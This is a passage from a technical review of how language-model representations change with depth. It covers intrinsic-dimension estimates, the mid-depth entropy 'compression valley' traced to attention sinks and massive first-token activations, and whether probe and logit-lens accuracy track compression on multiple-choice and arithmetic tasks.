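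This is a plausible account of the profile across layers, and it fits the strip example, but it doesn't make the two kinds of measure interchangeable. Lee and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a sentence raises linear dimension and lowers intrinsic dimension. Similarly, when Mordacq and colleagues trained DINO, an image model that learns without labels, its IdEst value fell while its effective rank, an entropy-based measure of linear spread, rose. A nearest-neighbour estimate therefore still provides information that entropy doesn't.

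### Which claims survive

The best reply to Schulte and Rügamer is that the estimates were meant to describe the data at finite distances, not in the limit of zero distance. Cheng and colleagues ran GRIDE at several scales because, they state, the dimension of almost every real system depends on the scale of measurement. A plateau across scales shows that the estimate describes a range of distances and not just an accident of the two closest points. It doesn't refute the theorem, since the zigzag would also have a plateau, at 2.

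Their controls matter more, because the Lipschitz argument can't explain the results. It applies equally to normal and shuffled text, and to Pythia before and after most of its training, yet the estimates differ greatly in both comparisons. The estimates must therefore reflect something that training has put into the representations, whether or not "dimension" is the right word for it. Cheng and colleagues' findings on neighbour ranks and probe accuracy don't depend on a dimension estimate, although linking those findings to the peak does.

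An estimate can also be useful without matching the true dimension. Across 33 pretrained image models, Mordacq and colleagues found that those with lower IdEst values tended to have higher linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet (rank correlation −0.74). They compared the final representations of different models, so the result provides little evidence about the layers within one model.

The claim that estimated dimension rises and then falls with depth survives, provided that it comes with the sample size and the range of neighbours. Several common statements need rewording:

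| Common wording | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The middle-layer representations lie on a 20-dimensional surface. | At the spacing of 10,000 prompts, the estimated dimension is about 20. |
| The early layers expand the data into more dimensions. | More directions affect the distances between prompts. In last-token vectors, part of the rise may be a true increase. |
| The late layers remove dimensions. | Fewer directions dominate the distances. The others may have shrunk without disappearing. |
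| The estimate is a lower bound. | The estimate tends to be too low for clean, high-dimensional data and can be far too high for noisy, low-dimensional data. |

The third change matters most for readout. If the late fall in estimated dimension only means that some directions have shrunk relative to others, it doesn't show that the model has discarded the alternatives to its answer. Only a direct test of what each layer still contains, such as a probe, could show that.

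## The opposite shape: a mid-depth drop in entropy

The middle layers of a language model are its most compressed part by one widely used measure, matrix-based entropy (the entropy of the normalised squared singular values). Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, computed it over the tokens of single Wikipedia prompts and found that it dropped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. The drop deepened during training, and it was larger in bigger models across the Pythia range from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. Researchers call this drop the compression valley.

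The best text embeddings also often came from layers near the middle. Skean and colleagues used each layer's output to represent whole texts and scored it on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts, clustering them and judging how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, with an average gain of 2% to 16%. An earlier paper from largely the same group, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), reports a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and accuracy on exam questions in Llama-3-8B. Skean and colleagues concluded that the middle layers act as an information bottleneck, which discards noise and keeps what the tasks need.

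The paper's own comparison of architectures weakens that conclusion. BERT, a transformer that attends to text in both directions, has high entropy at all depths, and Mamba, which does not use attention, has a fairly flat entropy profile. Both still gave their best embeddings at intermediate layers, so a model can have good middle layers without a mid-depth drop in entropy.

### One oversized vector

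*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced the valley to a single token. In most large language models, the residual-stream vector of the first token, usually a beginning-of-sequence marker, becomes much longer than the others within the first few layers. A few of its entries, called massive activations, reach thousands of times the typical size. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models from five families. Entropy dropped at the layers where the length (norm) of the first token's vector jumped. In Pythia-410M, both changes happened at layer 5 for every input.

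Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the oversized vector appears abruptly in one layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B). The normalisation step before the MLP amplifies the first token much more than the others, and the MLP then turns this into a massive activation. Once the MLP has added the vector to the residual stream, the vector's length and direction barely change through the middle layers. This fits another of Skean and colleagues' findings, that the drop in entropy is strong in the residual stream but only mild in the separate outputs of the sublayers.

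Each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier tokens. In these middle layers, many heads put most of that weight on the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention on average rose to nearly 100% at the layers where the norm jumped. Heads copy almost no information from the first token, so a head that attends mostly to it adds almost nothing to the stream.

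Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's norm correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy and at 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads. Llama-3-8B was an extreme outlier because its first token has an unusually large norm in almost every layer, so the norm barely changes between layers. If the norm jumps and the entropy collapses at one layer, the correlation between their changes will be near −1 whatever happens at the other layers, so the proof and the ablation below are stronger evidence.

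Another problem with the bottleneck interpretation is that the vector producing the valley contains essentially nothing about the question or its answer. It belongs to the first token, which can't attend to later tokens and so never receives information from the rest of the prompt. If every prompt starts with the same marker, that marker's vector at any given layer is identical for every prompt. In models without a marker, the vector depends only on the first token of the text, and Shi and colleagues found that it points in almost the same direction for very different inputs. The valley is therefore not evidence that the model has discarded information about the text.

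### Why the entropy has to fall

Stack the token vectors $x_0, x_1, \dots$ of one prompt as the rows of a matrix $X$, with the first token as $x_0$. Let $M = \|x_0\|^2$, and let $R$ be the sum of the other squared norms. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$, and define the alignment

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i,$$

which is 0 if all the other tokens are perpendicular to the first and 1 if they all lie along the same line. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest singular value satisfies $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$:

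1. The square of the largest singular value is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all vectors $v$ of length 1. Any particular choice of $v$ therefore gives a lower bound.
2. Choose $v = x_0/\|x_0\|$, the direction of the first token. Then $\|Xv\|^2$ is the sum of the squared projections of all the tokens onto that direction.
3. The first token contributes $M$ to this sum, and every other token contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$. Together the others contribute $\alpha R$.

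The squared singular values add up to $M + R$. Writing $c = M/R$, the largest one has a share of at least

$$p = \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

For a given largest share, the entropy is highest when the remaining singular values are all equal. With $r$ singular values in total, this gives

$$H \le -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1),$$

provided that $p$ is at least $1/r$, which holds whenever one token dominates.

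If $c = 1{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $r = 100$, then $p = 1000.1/1001 \approx 0.9991$. The three terms are about 0.0009, 0.0063 and 0.0041, so the entropy is at most 0.011 nats. Without the oversized token, it could be as high as $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. This upper bound corresponds to 1.01 effective directions, however the other 99 tokens are arranged.

The ratio $c$ is the first token's squared norm divided by the sum of the other tokens' squared norms, so it depends on the length of the prompt. The table assumes that the other tokens have equal norms, that $\alpha$ is 0.1, and that the rank equals the number of tokens.

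| First token's norm relative to each other token | Tokens in the prompt | $c$ | Highest possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 100 | 10,101 | 0.001 |
| 315 times | 100 | about 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 100 times | 100 | 101 | 0.09 |
| 100 times | 1,024 | 9.8 | 0.87 |
| 10 times | 100 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

The same model can therefore have a deeper valley on short prompts than on long ones. The valley can also form without the first token's norm growing. In Gemma-7B, all the token norms start high, and the model shrinks those of the other tokens.

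In Pythia-410M, the bound was loose in the early layers and nearly exact in the middle ones, where $\alpha R$ was small compared with $M$. Alignment may matter more in deeper layers. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the first token's direction stays almost fixed across layers while the other tokens gradually turn towards it.

### Removing the oversized vector

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the mechanism by deleting the MLP's update to the first token at the layers where its norm jumps. They kept the attention update and did not edit any other token. In Llama-3-8B, a single deletion at the first layer kept the first token's norm within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms and reduced the share of sink heads from between 0.85 and 1 to zero. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper gives these values in bits but plots them as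 normalised entropy, so the size of the drop is easier to interpret than the levels. In Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M, the norm grows in several steps. Deleting one step made the entropy valley shallower, and deleting all of them removed it.

The theorem shows that an oversized vector is enough to force the entropy down. In the ablation, removing that vector from these models leaves no other drop of similar depth. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention that in some models the sinks persist even after the compression is gone.

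Models trained with gated attention, in which a learned gate can scale down each head's output, are a useful comparison because they don't have to be edited after training. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found no clear compression valley and much weaker sinks in such models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), gates that respond to the current representation removed both the sinks and the massive activations, with very little effect on how well the model predicted text. Fixed gates removed neither. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports smaller massive activations in a gated version of Pythia-410M.

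A plausible explanation is that a head without a gate can only switch off its output by attending to a token that contributes nothing, while a head with a gate doesn't need to. A sink also doesn't require a massive activation. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes a model with a stronger sink than its baseline but much smaller norms. Whatever the explanation, a language model can predict text about equally well without a valley.

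### Entropy without the first token

The ablation changes everything the model computes afterwards, so it can't show how the other tokens are arranged in the unmodified model. The simplest test would be to leave the first token out when computing the entropy. No one appears to have published this measurement layer by layer.

The ordinary entropy is almost no help here. If the first token is perpendicular to the rest, the entropy splits into two parts:

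$$H = h(p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a two-way split with shares $p$ and $1-p$, and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of all the other tokens. At $c = 1{,}000$ the factor $1-p$ is about 0.001. If the entropy of the other tokens halved from 4 nats to 2, the total would change by only 0.002. The other tokens could be compressing, expanding or doing neither, and the curve would look the same.

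*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) provides the closest available test. Wang collected about 31,000 token vectors from 256 texts in Qwen3-0.6B and computed two measures of linear spread. One is the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues. The other, RankMe, uses singular values without squaring them, which makes it less sensitive to one dominant direction. Wang then rescaled all the vectors to the same length and repeated the measurements. The first tokens make up less than 1% of the vectors, so they have little influence after rescaling.

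| Measure | Vectors | Layer 14 of 28 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | original | 1.06 | 193 |
| Effective rank | equal lengths | 309 | 192 |
| RankMe | original | 120 | 771 |
| RankMe | equal lengths | 718 | 765 |

At layer 14, a single direction accounted for 99.5% of the original variance. Rescaling raised the effective rank there almost 300-fold and left the last layer's effective rank unchanged, so the middle layer ended up with the higher dimension by this measure. RankMe was still slightly lower in the middle layer. Most of the valley in this model therefore comes from vector length, but whether the middle layers have more linear dimensions than the last one depends on the statistic. This evidence is limited to two layers of one small model, and rescaling also removes any differences in length among the other tokens.

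The singular-value version is never smaller than the exponential of matrix-based entropy, because squaring the singular values makes unequal shares more unequal. Singular values of 2 and 1, for example, give 1.89 without squaring and 1.65 with it. Skean and colleagues state the inequality in the wrong direction.

In another experiment, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026, *Surfing the Activation Wave*) computed matrix-based entropy in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B after discarding the 70% of tokens at which the model was most certain about what came next. The dip remained, but they didn't specifically discard the first token, so that token may still have caused it.

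### Entropy and intrinsic dimension over the same tokens

The drop in entropy seems to contradict the peak in intrinsic dimension, which also occurs in the middle layers, but the two results come from different measures applied to different sets of vectors. Cheng and colleagues collected only the last-token vector from each of 10,000 prompts, so their data excluded the first token, whose vector is unusually large. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) shows how much token position matters in Llama-3.1. One coordinate accounts for 32% of the variance in the residual stream at ordinary text positions. This outlier is absent at the token whose vector determines how the model responds, where the participation ratio is between 10 and 14.

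To find out which difference reverses the shape, we have to change the cloud and keep the measure, as Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) did in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*. They took 2,244 texts from the Pile, cut each to 1,024 tokens, and estimated the intrinsic dimension of each text's token cloud at every layer of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. The dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and GRIDE and two other nearest-neighbour estimators gave similar curves.

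Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B are also among the models in which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the drop in entropy. Within one prompt, intrinsic dimension is therefore high in layers where entropy is low. The two studies used different texts, but this is unlikely to explain the contrast, because the drop looked much the same on mathematics, code and ordinary prose. So changing the measure is enough to reverse the shape, even when both studies use the tokens of single prompts.

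To see why, suppose 1,023 tokens vary equally in ten directions, and one more token points in an eleventh direction with a norm 1,000 times as large. Adding that token lowers the entropy from $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats to about 0.01. A nearest-neighbour estimator gives about ten dimensions with or without it, because the estimator averages over points and this token is only one of 1,024. The token's first and second neighbours are almost equally far away, so it adds almost nothing to the sum of log ratios in the TwoNN formula and raises the estimate by about 0.1%.

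The choice of cloud still affects the level of intrinsic dimension and its response to shuffling. Viswanathan and colleagues found dimensions of around 10 within a prompt, compared with around 40 across prompts. They also found that shuffling the tokens raised the peak within a prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that it lowered the peak across prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the tokens of a coherent text share a meaning, which restricts how much they can vary, and that shuffling removes this restriction. Replacing words with random ones while keeping the order had a similar effect. The increase was measurable when 10% of the words were replaced and usually levelled off at 40% to 60%.

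They also linked intrinsic dimension to the model's uncertainty, which is relevant to the late fall. Texts with a higher intrinsic dimension had higher average surprisal, and this correlation was already present in the early layers. Cheng and colleagues had found a weak correlation in the opposite direction, but they compared different models and corpora, while Viswanathan and colleagues compared texts within one model.

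At the last layer, the connection between dimension and entropy has a fairly simple explanation. The unembedding is linear, so the logits have nearly the same dimension as the vectors that produce them. Suppose only $D$ tokens are possible and the model's predictions are spread evenly over all the ways of dividing probability among them. The average entropy of a prediction is then $1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/D$, which is close to $\ln D - 0.42$ for large $D$. With 10 possible tokens it is 1.9 nats, and with 100 it is 4.2. Real predictions are not spread so evenly, but in Llama-3-8B the log dimension of the logits still had a correlation of 0.6 with the entropy of the predictions, so confident predictions do tend to go with low dimension near the output. This correlation doesn't show whether the fall in dimension makes the predictions confident or is only a by-product of their confidence.

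### Three proposed phases

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the rise and fall of the first token's dominance to divide the network into three phases.

| Phase | Relative depth | Norms | Typical attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0–20% | no token dominates | spread over many earlier tokens |
| Compression | 20–85% | the first token dominates | mostly on the first token |
| Refinement | 85–100% | norms become similar | on the current token, the previous one or a few others |

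The boundaries are approximate. In Llama-3-8B the oversized vector appears at the first layer, so there is hardly any mixing phase. The third phase also develops gradually, because the norms of the other tokens begin to rise at 40% to 60% depth. By the end, the first token's norm has gone from more than 1,000 times theirs to less than 10 times. In a 100-token prompt, this raises the upper limit on entropy from about 0.001 to 2.7 nats.

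The second phase's name is misleading, because the low entropy comes from the first token and the content of the text need not be compressed. The late recovery in entropy is also largely an effect of norms, and it may not last to the output. In Goel and colleagues' measurements of Qwen3-4B, entropy reached 0.47 at layer 28 and then fell to 0.04 at the last layer (35). In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.72 at layer 26 to 0.53 at the last layer.

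### Where probes and the logit lens recover the answer

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then used both a trained probe and the logit lens to find the layers at which a model's answers are readable. Their main test was ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. They also used ARC Challenge, which has harder questions of the same kind; HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage; and WinoGrande, where it picks the word that fits a blank.

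When the answer options were scored with the logit lens at every layer, without worked examples, accuracy in sufficiently large models stayed almost flat until 40% to 60% depth, then rose sharply and kept improving in the last phase. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the final accuracy but didn't change the shape of the curve. Next-token prediction on Wikipedia text also improved late. Perplexity (the exponential of average surprisal) fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the output, and in several models the sharpest gains came in the last phase.

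They trained a separate linear probe on each layer of five models, using the same four datasets and a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment. Test accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% depth and then declined. The text-embedding tasks that Skean and colleagues used also gave their best results in this range, 10% to 20% higher than in the early and late layers.

The two methods therefore give opposite trends over the second half of the network. The most likely explanation is that the middle layers already contain information about the answer, but along directions that the unembedding doesn't use. Later layers then rewrite it in the form the output requires.

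These results are a problem for the claim that late compression makes answers decodable. The accuracy of trained probes peaks in roughly the same broad range of layers as intrinsic dimension, whereas the claim implies that it should improve as intrinsic dimension falls. Only logit-lens accuracy rises late, and it does so while intrinsic dimension across prompts is falling and entropy within a prompt is mostly rising again. Whether answers reach the output's format during a compression or an expansion therefore depends on the measure. At most, these results support the claim that the late fall in intrinsic dimension accompanies the model's preparation of its output.

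If the answer only lies along different directions, the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, should recover it earlier than the plain lens does. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tried the tuned lens on three models and saw no meaningful difference in the curves, which complicates this account. This may be because a tuned lens is trained on general text, where the directions that separate the answers to science questions hardly affect the training loss. The probe may also be using information that the model turns into a prediction only in later layers, or not at all.

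The two tests also involve somewhat different tasks. The evaluation software used for the lens normally scores ARC by the probability of each option's full text, which can be several tokens long, whereas the probe only has to choose a label.

The evidence for the decline in probe accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the early rise. Each probe was trained for only one pass through the data, with the same learning rate at every layer and a single random seed. ARC Easy has about 2,250 training questions, so at the batch sizes used, each probe's thousands of weights were updated only about 70 to 140 times. The vectors also grow longer in the late layers, which changes the effect of a fixed learning rate. At the last layer, the logit lens is a linear map of the normalised vector, so a well-trained probe applied to the same positions should do about as well as the lens. If it does much worse,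 poor training is a more likely cause than a loss of information.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression itself helps the probes, because relevant features are easier to separate in a low-dimensional space. The evidence for this is weak. Their compression phase covers about two thirds of the network, so a mid-depth peak in probe performance would fall within it whether or not compression caused the peak. BERT's middle layers have the same advantage on embedding tasks, although its entropy doesn't drop at mid-depth. A vector that is the same for every prompt also can't help a probe separate one answer from another.

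The oversized token might still help indirectly. When most heads attend to it, they stop mixing information between the other tokens, which could preserve distinctions that a probe can use. Training probes on gated models, or on Llama-3-8B with the first token's update deleted, would show whether accuracy still peaks at mid-depth without the drop in entropy.

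## Multiple-choice answers in 28 models

Joshi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the answer becomes readable as the dimension falls. They estimated intrinsic dimension and logit-lens accuracy at every layer of the same models, on the same multiple-choice questions. They concluded that the two are tightly linked, and that later layers compress the representations towards the decision. Their results support a weaker claim, mainly because the clearest fall in dimension is outside the residual stream and doesn't appear on every task.

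### Models, questions and measurements

The models are openly available and have between 14 million and 13 billion parameters. They come from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Phi, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Pythia families. (The paper counts 28 models but lists 29, and its accuracy tables cover 19.)

Two of the ten datasets, COPA and COLD, test causal reasoning with 1,000 questions each. In each question, the model must choose which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. Four datasets contain exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, each with four options. The largest has 4,705 humanities questions, and the STEM set has 3,018. In the remaining four, the model must identify the topic of a news story (AG News) or the sentiment of a film review (Rotten Tomatoes and SST2), or judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

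Each prompt tells the model to choose an option, then gives the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". The next token should be the letter of the right option. Joshi and colleagues shuffled the options, so a model that always picks A scores at about chance. At each layer, they recorded the vector at the last position, which gives one point per question.

They ran TwoNN without the largest 10% of ratios, the maximum-likelihood estimator averaged over 12 to 24 neighbours, and GRIDE with the 20th and 40th neighbours. All three gave similar trends, and the main results use GRIDE. The printed log-likelihood for GRIDE has a coefficient of $n_2-n_1+1$, but the density implies $n_2-n_1-1$. If their code has the same error, the GRIDE estimates are about 15% too high at every layer, which would not change the shape of the curves.

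The estimates range from about 5 to 38. Their absolute values are not strictly comparable between datasets, because the 40 nearest neighbours make up 4% of the COPA questions but only 1.3% of the STEM questions.

Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy by applying the logit lens to the residual stream and comparing the scores of the option letters, so chance is 50% with two options and 25% with four. They did not train probes, so a layer that encodes the answer along directions the unembedding doesn't use can still score at chance.

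### MLP outputs and the residual stream

Joshi and colleagues estimated the dimension of the MLPs' updates and, separately, the dimension of the residual stream after each update is added. The dimension of the updates rises in the early layers, peaks in the middle and then falls. The dimension of the residual stream changes more smoothly and often either keeps rising or keeps falling.

The paper's abstract and overview figure don't make this difference clear. The abstract describes expansion and compression in the layers generally, and the figure's caption places a sharp peak in the residual stream, whereas the results section places the clear hump in the MLP outputs.

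The dimension of the MLP updates can fall while the dimension of the stream stays the same. Suppose the stream varies by one unit along each of 20 directions. The MLP's update varies by a tenth of a unit along 15 of them at layer 16, but along only 3 at layer 28. The dimension of the updates has fallen from 15 to 3, but the stream still has 20 dimensions. In this example, the late MLPs make simpler corrections, and everything that earlier layers wrote is still in the stream.

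The unembedding is applied to the residual stream, so a claim about what can be read from the stream requires measuring the dimension of the stream itself. When Joshi and colleagues match the hump to the rise in accuracy, they compare the dimension of the MLP updates with the accuracy of the stream. This comparison may still show when the MLPs change what they do, but it can't show that the stream has lost the alternatives to the answer.

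Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, measured the stream itself on similar tasks, applying TwoNN to the last-token vectors of 5,000 prompts per dataset in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models. On AG News, the dimension rose and then fell in all four models. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, the dimension did not consistently rise and fall when the prompt contained one worked example or none. So the late fall in the stream depends on the dataset, even within the same four models.

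### COPA and MMLU-STEM

COPA gives the strongest evidence of a link between compression and the answer. The dimension of the MLP outputs peaks sharply, and accuracy rises steeply as the dimension then drops. On MMLU-STEM, the dimension curve is flatter, and accuracy rises through the layers without prominent compression. Llama-3-8B still reaches 50% on these questions, twice the chance level, so an answer can become readable without a large drop in dimension.

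Joshi and colleagues attribute the contrast to COPA being a reasoning task and STEM being fact retrieval. They may be right, but the datasets also differ in number of options, prompt length and number of questions, any of which could affect the curves. Many STEM exam questions also require calculation, so "fact retrieval" doesn't describe them well.

They nevertheless report that on MMLU the sharpest increase in accuracy always follows the peak in dimension. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because even a nearly flat curve has a highest point, and accuracy can rise after it without any meaningful compression.

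The paper also describes the timing in several ways: dimension peaks when confident predictions start, dimension peaks slightly before they start, or accuracy peaks at the layer where dimension drops. These are different predictions, and the paper has no table of the layers where each event occurs. Some agreement would arise by chance. If the peak in dimension and the jump in accuracy each fell at random within the same ten layers, they would be within two layers of each other 44% of the time.

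The timing can also be tested in far fewer than 28 models. On COPA, nine of the 19 models in the accuracy table finish within two percentage points of chance, so they have no rise in accuracy to compare with the change in dimension. On CoLA, no model beats the 70% baseline. The figures that plot accuracy against dimension for the multiple-choice tasks show only Llama models.

Joshi and colleagues add that the hump emerges only where accuracy rises well above the baseline, and they treat it as a marker of decision-making. That interpretation can't hold for the residual stream in general, because a peak also appears there when the model isn't asked to choose anything. Cheng and colleagues found one on ordinary text, and Baroni and colleagues found it again on Wikipedia passages that could end in any kind of word.

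### When the model settles on a letter

A gradual change in the representation can produce an abrupt rise in logit-lens accuracy. Suppose the lens has a bias that puts A's score one unit above B's on every question, and the signal for the right answer shifts this difference up or down by $s$. While $s$ is below 1, A always scores higher, so accuracy is 50%. If $s$ grows by 0.3 per layer, accuracy stays at 50% for three layers and jumps to 100% at the fourth. Subtracting the average difference between the two letters' scores at each layer would remove the bias, and the rise would then probably start earlier and look more gradual.

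In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used a more direct method to find the layer at which a model selects its answer letter. They gave the model the same question twice, with the right option in position A and then in position B. They then replaced the last-token vector at one layer of the first run with the vector from the same layer of the second run. If the model then answered B, the vector at that layer already determined the letter.

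In OLMo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, layer 24 played the key role in choosing the answer letter. The logit lens showed the largest increases in the letter's score later, at layers 26 and 29. This gap of two to five layers is large for a study whose interpretation depends on whether accuracy rises just before or just after a peak. Wiegreffe and colleagues also traced the choice mainly to attention sublayers, so the model doesn't seem to select the letter in the MLP outputs, where the hump is clearest.

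One of their tasks needs no outside knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and offers four lettered colours. The model only has to copy the answer and find its letter. Layer 24 was decisive both on this task and on the harder HellaSwag questions. The late rise in lens accuracy on multiple-choice questions may therefore reflect the model converting an answer into a letter, and it could have worked out the answer much earlier.

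On the same kind of task, dimensionality follows the opposite pattern when measured across the tokens of a single prompt. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) tested 14 models on 12 benchmarks, including COPA, and computed the effective rank over all token positions for each prompt and layer. The effective rank fell to a minimum in the middle layers and then rose. The models' preference for the right answer became clear well after the minimum, while the effective rank was rising.

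Eliasof subtracts the average token vector before computing the rank. In a 100-token prompt, an oversized first token keeps about 99% of its length after this subtraction, so the minimum probably has the same cause as the compression valley. The late rise seems to carry some information about the task. On knowledge questions, for example, the tokens of different answer options varied together more strongly in the late layers. The answer can therefore emerge while one measure falls and another rises, so neither a rise nor a fall alone is a reliable sign of readout.

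### Model size and worked examples

Joshi and colleagues report that larger models reach their peak dimension earlier and have a lower dimension at the last layer. They don't tabulate the positions of the peaks, but they give final-layer estimates for the MLP outputs on nine datasets, which can be compared within model families.

| Smaller and larger model | Datasets on which the larger model has the lower final-layer dimension |
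|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL | 0 of 9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M and 2.7B | 2 of 9 |
| Llama-2 7B and 13B | 3 of 9 |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B and 13B | 9 of 9 |

Only the chat models, which had further training on conversations, fit the claim. In the other three pairs, the larger model usually has the higher final-layer dimension. On COPA, for example, the estimate is 20.0 in Llama-2-7B and 26.3 in Llama-2-13B, although the larger model is almost 12 percentage points more accurate.

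Joshi and colleagues also report that few-shot prompts, which include worked examples before the question, lowered the final-layer dimension overall, especially in the MLP outputs. The dimension peaked earlier and fell more steeply in the better-performing models. The researchers interpret this as faster convergence on a decision.

They extended the test to 50 examples on arithmetic, using Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. More examples generally went with lower final-layer dimension and better accuracy, except in the 2.8B model. But in the smaller models, accuracy began to fall after a certain number of examples. A lower final-layer dimension doesn't guarantee that a model is using its prompt better.

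Janapati and Ji found that prompts with five examples had a dimension about 13 higher than prompts with none, averaged over models, datasets and all layers of the stream. This appears to contradict the few-shot result, but Joshi and colleagues measured the last MLP update. Worked examples could raise the dimension of the middle layers and still make the last update simpler.

### Final-layer dimension and accuracy across models

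If compression helped models answer, we might expect models with a lower final-layer dimension to be more accurate. Joshi and colleagues tested this first in six Llama models and then in all the models that performed better than the baseline. The table gives their rank correlations (Spearman's $\rho$) between accuracy and the dimension of the last MLP output. A negative value means models with lower dimension tended to be more accurate.

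| Dataset | Six Llama models | Models above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | −0.54 | −0.18 |
| COLD | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | −0.77 | −0.80 |
| SST2 | −0.94 | −0.66 |
| AG News | −0.77 | −0.12 |
| MMLU STEM | −0.37 | −0.21 |
| MMLU Humanities | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| MMLU Other | −0.41 | −0.18 |

All the Llama correlations are negative, but they come from only six models. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one on SST2 does. Removing a single model can also change a correlation a lot. Without Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the correlation on COPA shrinks from −0.54 to −0.20.

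Joshi and colleagues write that the correlation disappears in the wider set of models. That is roughly right for COPA, AG News and MMLU, but the correlation stays strong on COLD and on both sentiment datasets. There may be a real relationship on some two-option tasks, but it isn't a general one. It is absent on COPA, where compression and accuracy seemed to go together most clearly within a model.

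The result also depends on which models count as above baseline. On COPA, the chosen models average 74.5% accuracy. The 13 models in the accuracy table that score above 50% average 68%, so the actual cut-off must have been stricter than 50%. Across those 13 models, the rank correlation is slightly positive, at about 0.25.

On COPA, for example, GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct have the same final-layer dimension, 15.41, but GPT-2 answers 48.9% of the questions correctly, which is no better than guessing, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers 84.8%. Mistral-7B has the highest dimension of all the models, 27.67, and answers 80.1% correctly.

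Joshi and colleagues therefore call final-layer dimension a very weak proxy for how well a model generalises. They also describe the link between dimension and accuracy across layers as a correlation, and the order of events as only a weak hint that the link is causal.

### Arithmetic and years

Joshi and colleagues also ran two tasks without answer options on Pythia models at ten training checkpoints. This time the published curves are for the residual stream. In the arithmetic task, the model has to add or multiply a number between 0 and 99 and a number between 1 and 50, for example "What is 37 plus 12?" A layer is counted as correct only if it ranks the right number above everything else in the vocabulary, which is a much stricter test than ranking the right letter above one other.

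As training progressed, the dimension developed the familiar rise and fall across layers. In the larger models, however, accuracy began to rise immediately after the dimension reached a low point, which the paper calls a "reverse peak". Since the dimension increases again after this point, it and accuracy rise together at first.

The model might first discard irrelevant variation and then use the simplified representation to produce the result, which would preserve the link with compression. But the result itself could also raise the dimension. The sums alone can take 149 different values, and writing them into the last-token vector could add new variation between prompts. A layer-by-layer correlation can't separate these explanations. Blocking the result from reaching the last position would help, because the later rise should shrink if the result was causing it.

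In the other task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17", and any two-digit continuation above 43 is correct. Smaller models showed the hump. In larger models, the dimension changed very little across layers, and accuracy was already rising in the initial layers. If the logit lens is reliable in layers that early, the answer became readable in these models without a peak or fall in dimension.

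The accuracy may be misleading, because a layer that always favours "99" would be right for almost every starting year without containing any information about that year. Comparing the scores for different starting years would show whether the early layers use the year.

Joshi and colleagues argue from these tasks that compression isn't an artefact of multiple-choice prompts. The arithmetic results show that a rise and fall can occur without answer options, but not that the late fall has the same size or the same relation to the answer in both formats. The arithmetic and multiple-choice experiments also differ in their models, question content, scoring and place of measurement.

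### How a one-letter answer could lower the dimension

In a multiple-choice prompt, the model has to produce one of a few letters. With two options, one number, the difference between their logits, determines their relative probabilities. With four options, it takes three numbers. An open question can have thousands of plausible next words, so its output can vary in many more ways. Part of the late fall in dimensionality may therefore reflect the small number of possible outputs, and the fall might appear whenever a model is about to write a single letter.

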